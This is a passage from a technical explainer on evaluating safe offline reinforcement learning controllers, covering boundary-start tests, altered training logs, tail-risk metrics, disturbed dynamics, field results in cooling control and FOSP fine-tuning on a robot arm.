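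The next test starts episodes near the boundary. Suppose one ordinary episode in 100 brings the car close to its minimum stopping distance, and crashes happen only in those episodes. Then 3,000 ordinary episodes contain about 30 informative ones. If the engineer instead starts 300 episodes close to the boundary and sees no crash, the crash rate in such episodes is below 1%, and the overall rate is below 0.01%. Ordinary testing would need 30,000 episodes to show this. The calculation requires a good estimate of how often the policy gets close to the boundary, and the chosen starts have to resemble the situations it reaches there. All of them should lie inside the feasible region, because no policy can avoid a crash from a state outside it, such as (2, 3).

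A method should also be tested on altered training logs. The most important test removes all violations from the log and retrains the policy. In one such test, FISOR went from meeting the cost limit on all 17 tasks to exceeding it on all of them. DSRL includes filters that simulate other defects. One removes the higher-reward half of the low-cost runs, which leaves a log where high reward mostly comes with high cost. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, this usually raised both the reward and the cost of the learned policies. Another relabels up to 10% of the high-cost runs as low-cost and high-reward, as might happen if a safety driver's interventions went unrecorded. Some methods then performed much worse, including CPQ, whose reward fell and cost rose in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

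Results should describe the bad episodes as well as the average. Useful measures are the share of episodes over the cost limit, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, and the result of the worst training run. Estimating the tail takes many episodes, since the worst 5% of 60 episodes is only three.

Finally, the engineer should test the policy under changed dynamics. From (9, 3), the best policy for the toy car coasts twice and reaches (3, 3), where it has to brake at once. If the brakes fail on that step, the car rolls to (0, 3) and then hits the wall. To survive one missed braking step, a policy must start braking at a distance of at least v(v + 1)/2. At speed 3, that is 6 units, compared with 3 if the brakes always work. Both policies avoid the wall in an unchanged simulator. The engineer should therefore add weaker brakes, delayed sensors or a heavier load, increase the disturbance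 gradually, and report the level at which violations begin.

### Tests on real equipment

There is much less evidence from field deployments than from benchmarks. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments of learned cooling control "has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication". It describes low double-digit percentage reductions in cooling costs compared with manually configured systems. It also describes a design that starts from imitation and corrects risky actions afterwards. This design had far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on penalties in the reward, and it still saved substantial power.

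*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes live experiments that DeepMind and Google ran at two sites with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems. The learned controller saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. The main difficulties included evaluation, learning from offline data and satisfying constraints. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) cites DeepThermal, which uses offline reinforcement learning to optimise combustion in thermal power units.

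Energy savings measure a controller's usefulness but not its safety. For a machine that runs continuously, the zero-failure bound applies to time instead of episodes. If violations occur at a constant rate, three months without one show, at 95% confidence, only that they happen less than about once a month on average. Data from three mild months may also reveal nothing about how the controller behaves in a heatwave. A field report should therefore give the hours of operation, the number and size of the violations, and the number of times a person took over, with the same figures for the old controller under similar conditions.

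Before any of this, the engineer can let the policy propose actions while the existing controller keeps running the plant. This adds no risk and produces a list of situations where the two disagree. It can't show what would have happened if the policy's actions had been carried out, so the operators have to judge the disagreements.

### Fine-tuning after offline training

If a policy meets situations that its log didn't cover, it can continue learning from its own experience. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *FOSP*, tested this with policies that use camera images. FOSP first learns from the log a model of how images, rewards and costs develop, along with a cautious policy. It then freezes this policy and trains a second one next to it. At each step both policies propose an action, and FOSP chooses between them at random, favouring the one with the higher score:

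score = Q_r / (highest possible reward) − Q_c / (highest possible cost)

The frozen policy keeps early behaviour from deteriorating while the second policy learns. But the rule for choosing between their proposed actions only favours the one with the higher score and can't exclude the other. Each action is chosen with probability proportional to exp(score/α), so one that scores 2α lower than the alternative is still chosen 12% of the time.

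Fine-tuning raised the reward and lowered the cost on all five simulated navigation tasks. In one task, the average cost per episode fell from 18.1 to 0.1. This took 500,000 steps of practice in the simulator, far more than is possible on most real machines.

Cao and colleagues also tested FOSP on a real robot arm, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles. The three tasks used obstacles and targets that were not in the log. The table gives the share of 20 attempts that ended in a collision.

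| Task | Before fine-tuning | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Over the three tasks, fine-tuning reduced collisions from 32 in 60 attempts to 14, a drop unlikely to be due to chance, and raised the success rate from 30% to 58%. However, the arm still hit something in nearly a quarter of its attempts. It also collided in about 40% of attempts while it was learning, and offline training is meant to prevent collisions during learning. Failure rates this high may be acceptable for a slow arm in a laboratory, but not for a car or a chemical reactor.

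The mix of safe and unsafe runs in the log affected how the policy behaved at the start of fine-tuning. When most of the data was safe, the policy earned high rewards but often violated the safety constraints. When most of it was unsafe, the policy was too cautious. Cao and colleagues attribute both results to the learned model, which predicts costs poorly when one kind of example dominates. A policy trained on a mostly safe log is therefore likely to be riskiest at the start of fine-tuning.

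Li and Kooij's method keeps the safety cost under control while the policy is learning. It explores actions that might earn more reward, but it resolves conflicts between reward and cost before choosing a direction, and it adjusts how far exploration may go according to the cost. Because the method limits total cost, it still allows some violations. For a hard constraint, fine-tuning needs a shield or a backup controller that doesn't depend on the values being learned.

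Fine-tuning also invalidates earlier tests. Each update produces a new policy, so 3,000 episodes without a violation under the old version don't count towards the new one. If the policy changes after every run, each version is tested in only one run. It is better to collect data with a fixed policy, train a new version separately, and run the whole test plan on it before it replaces the old one.
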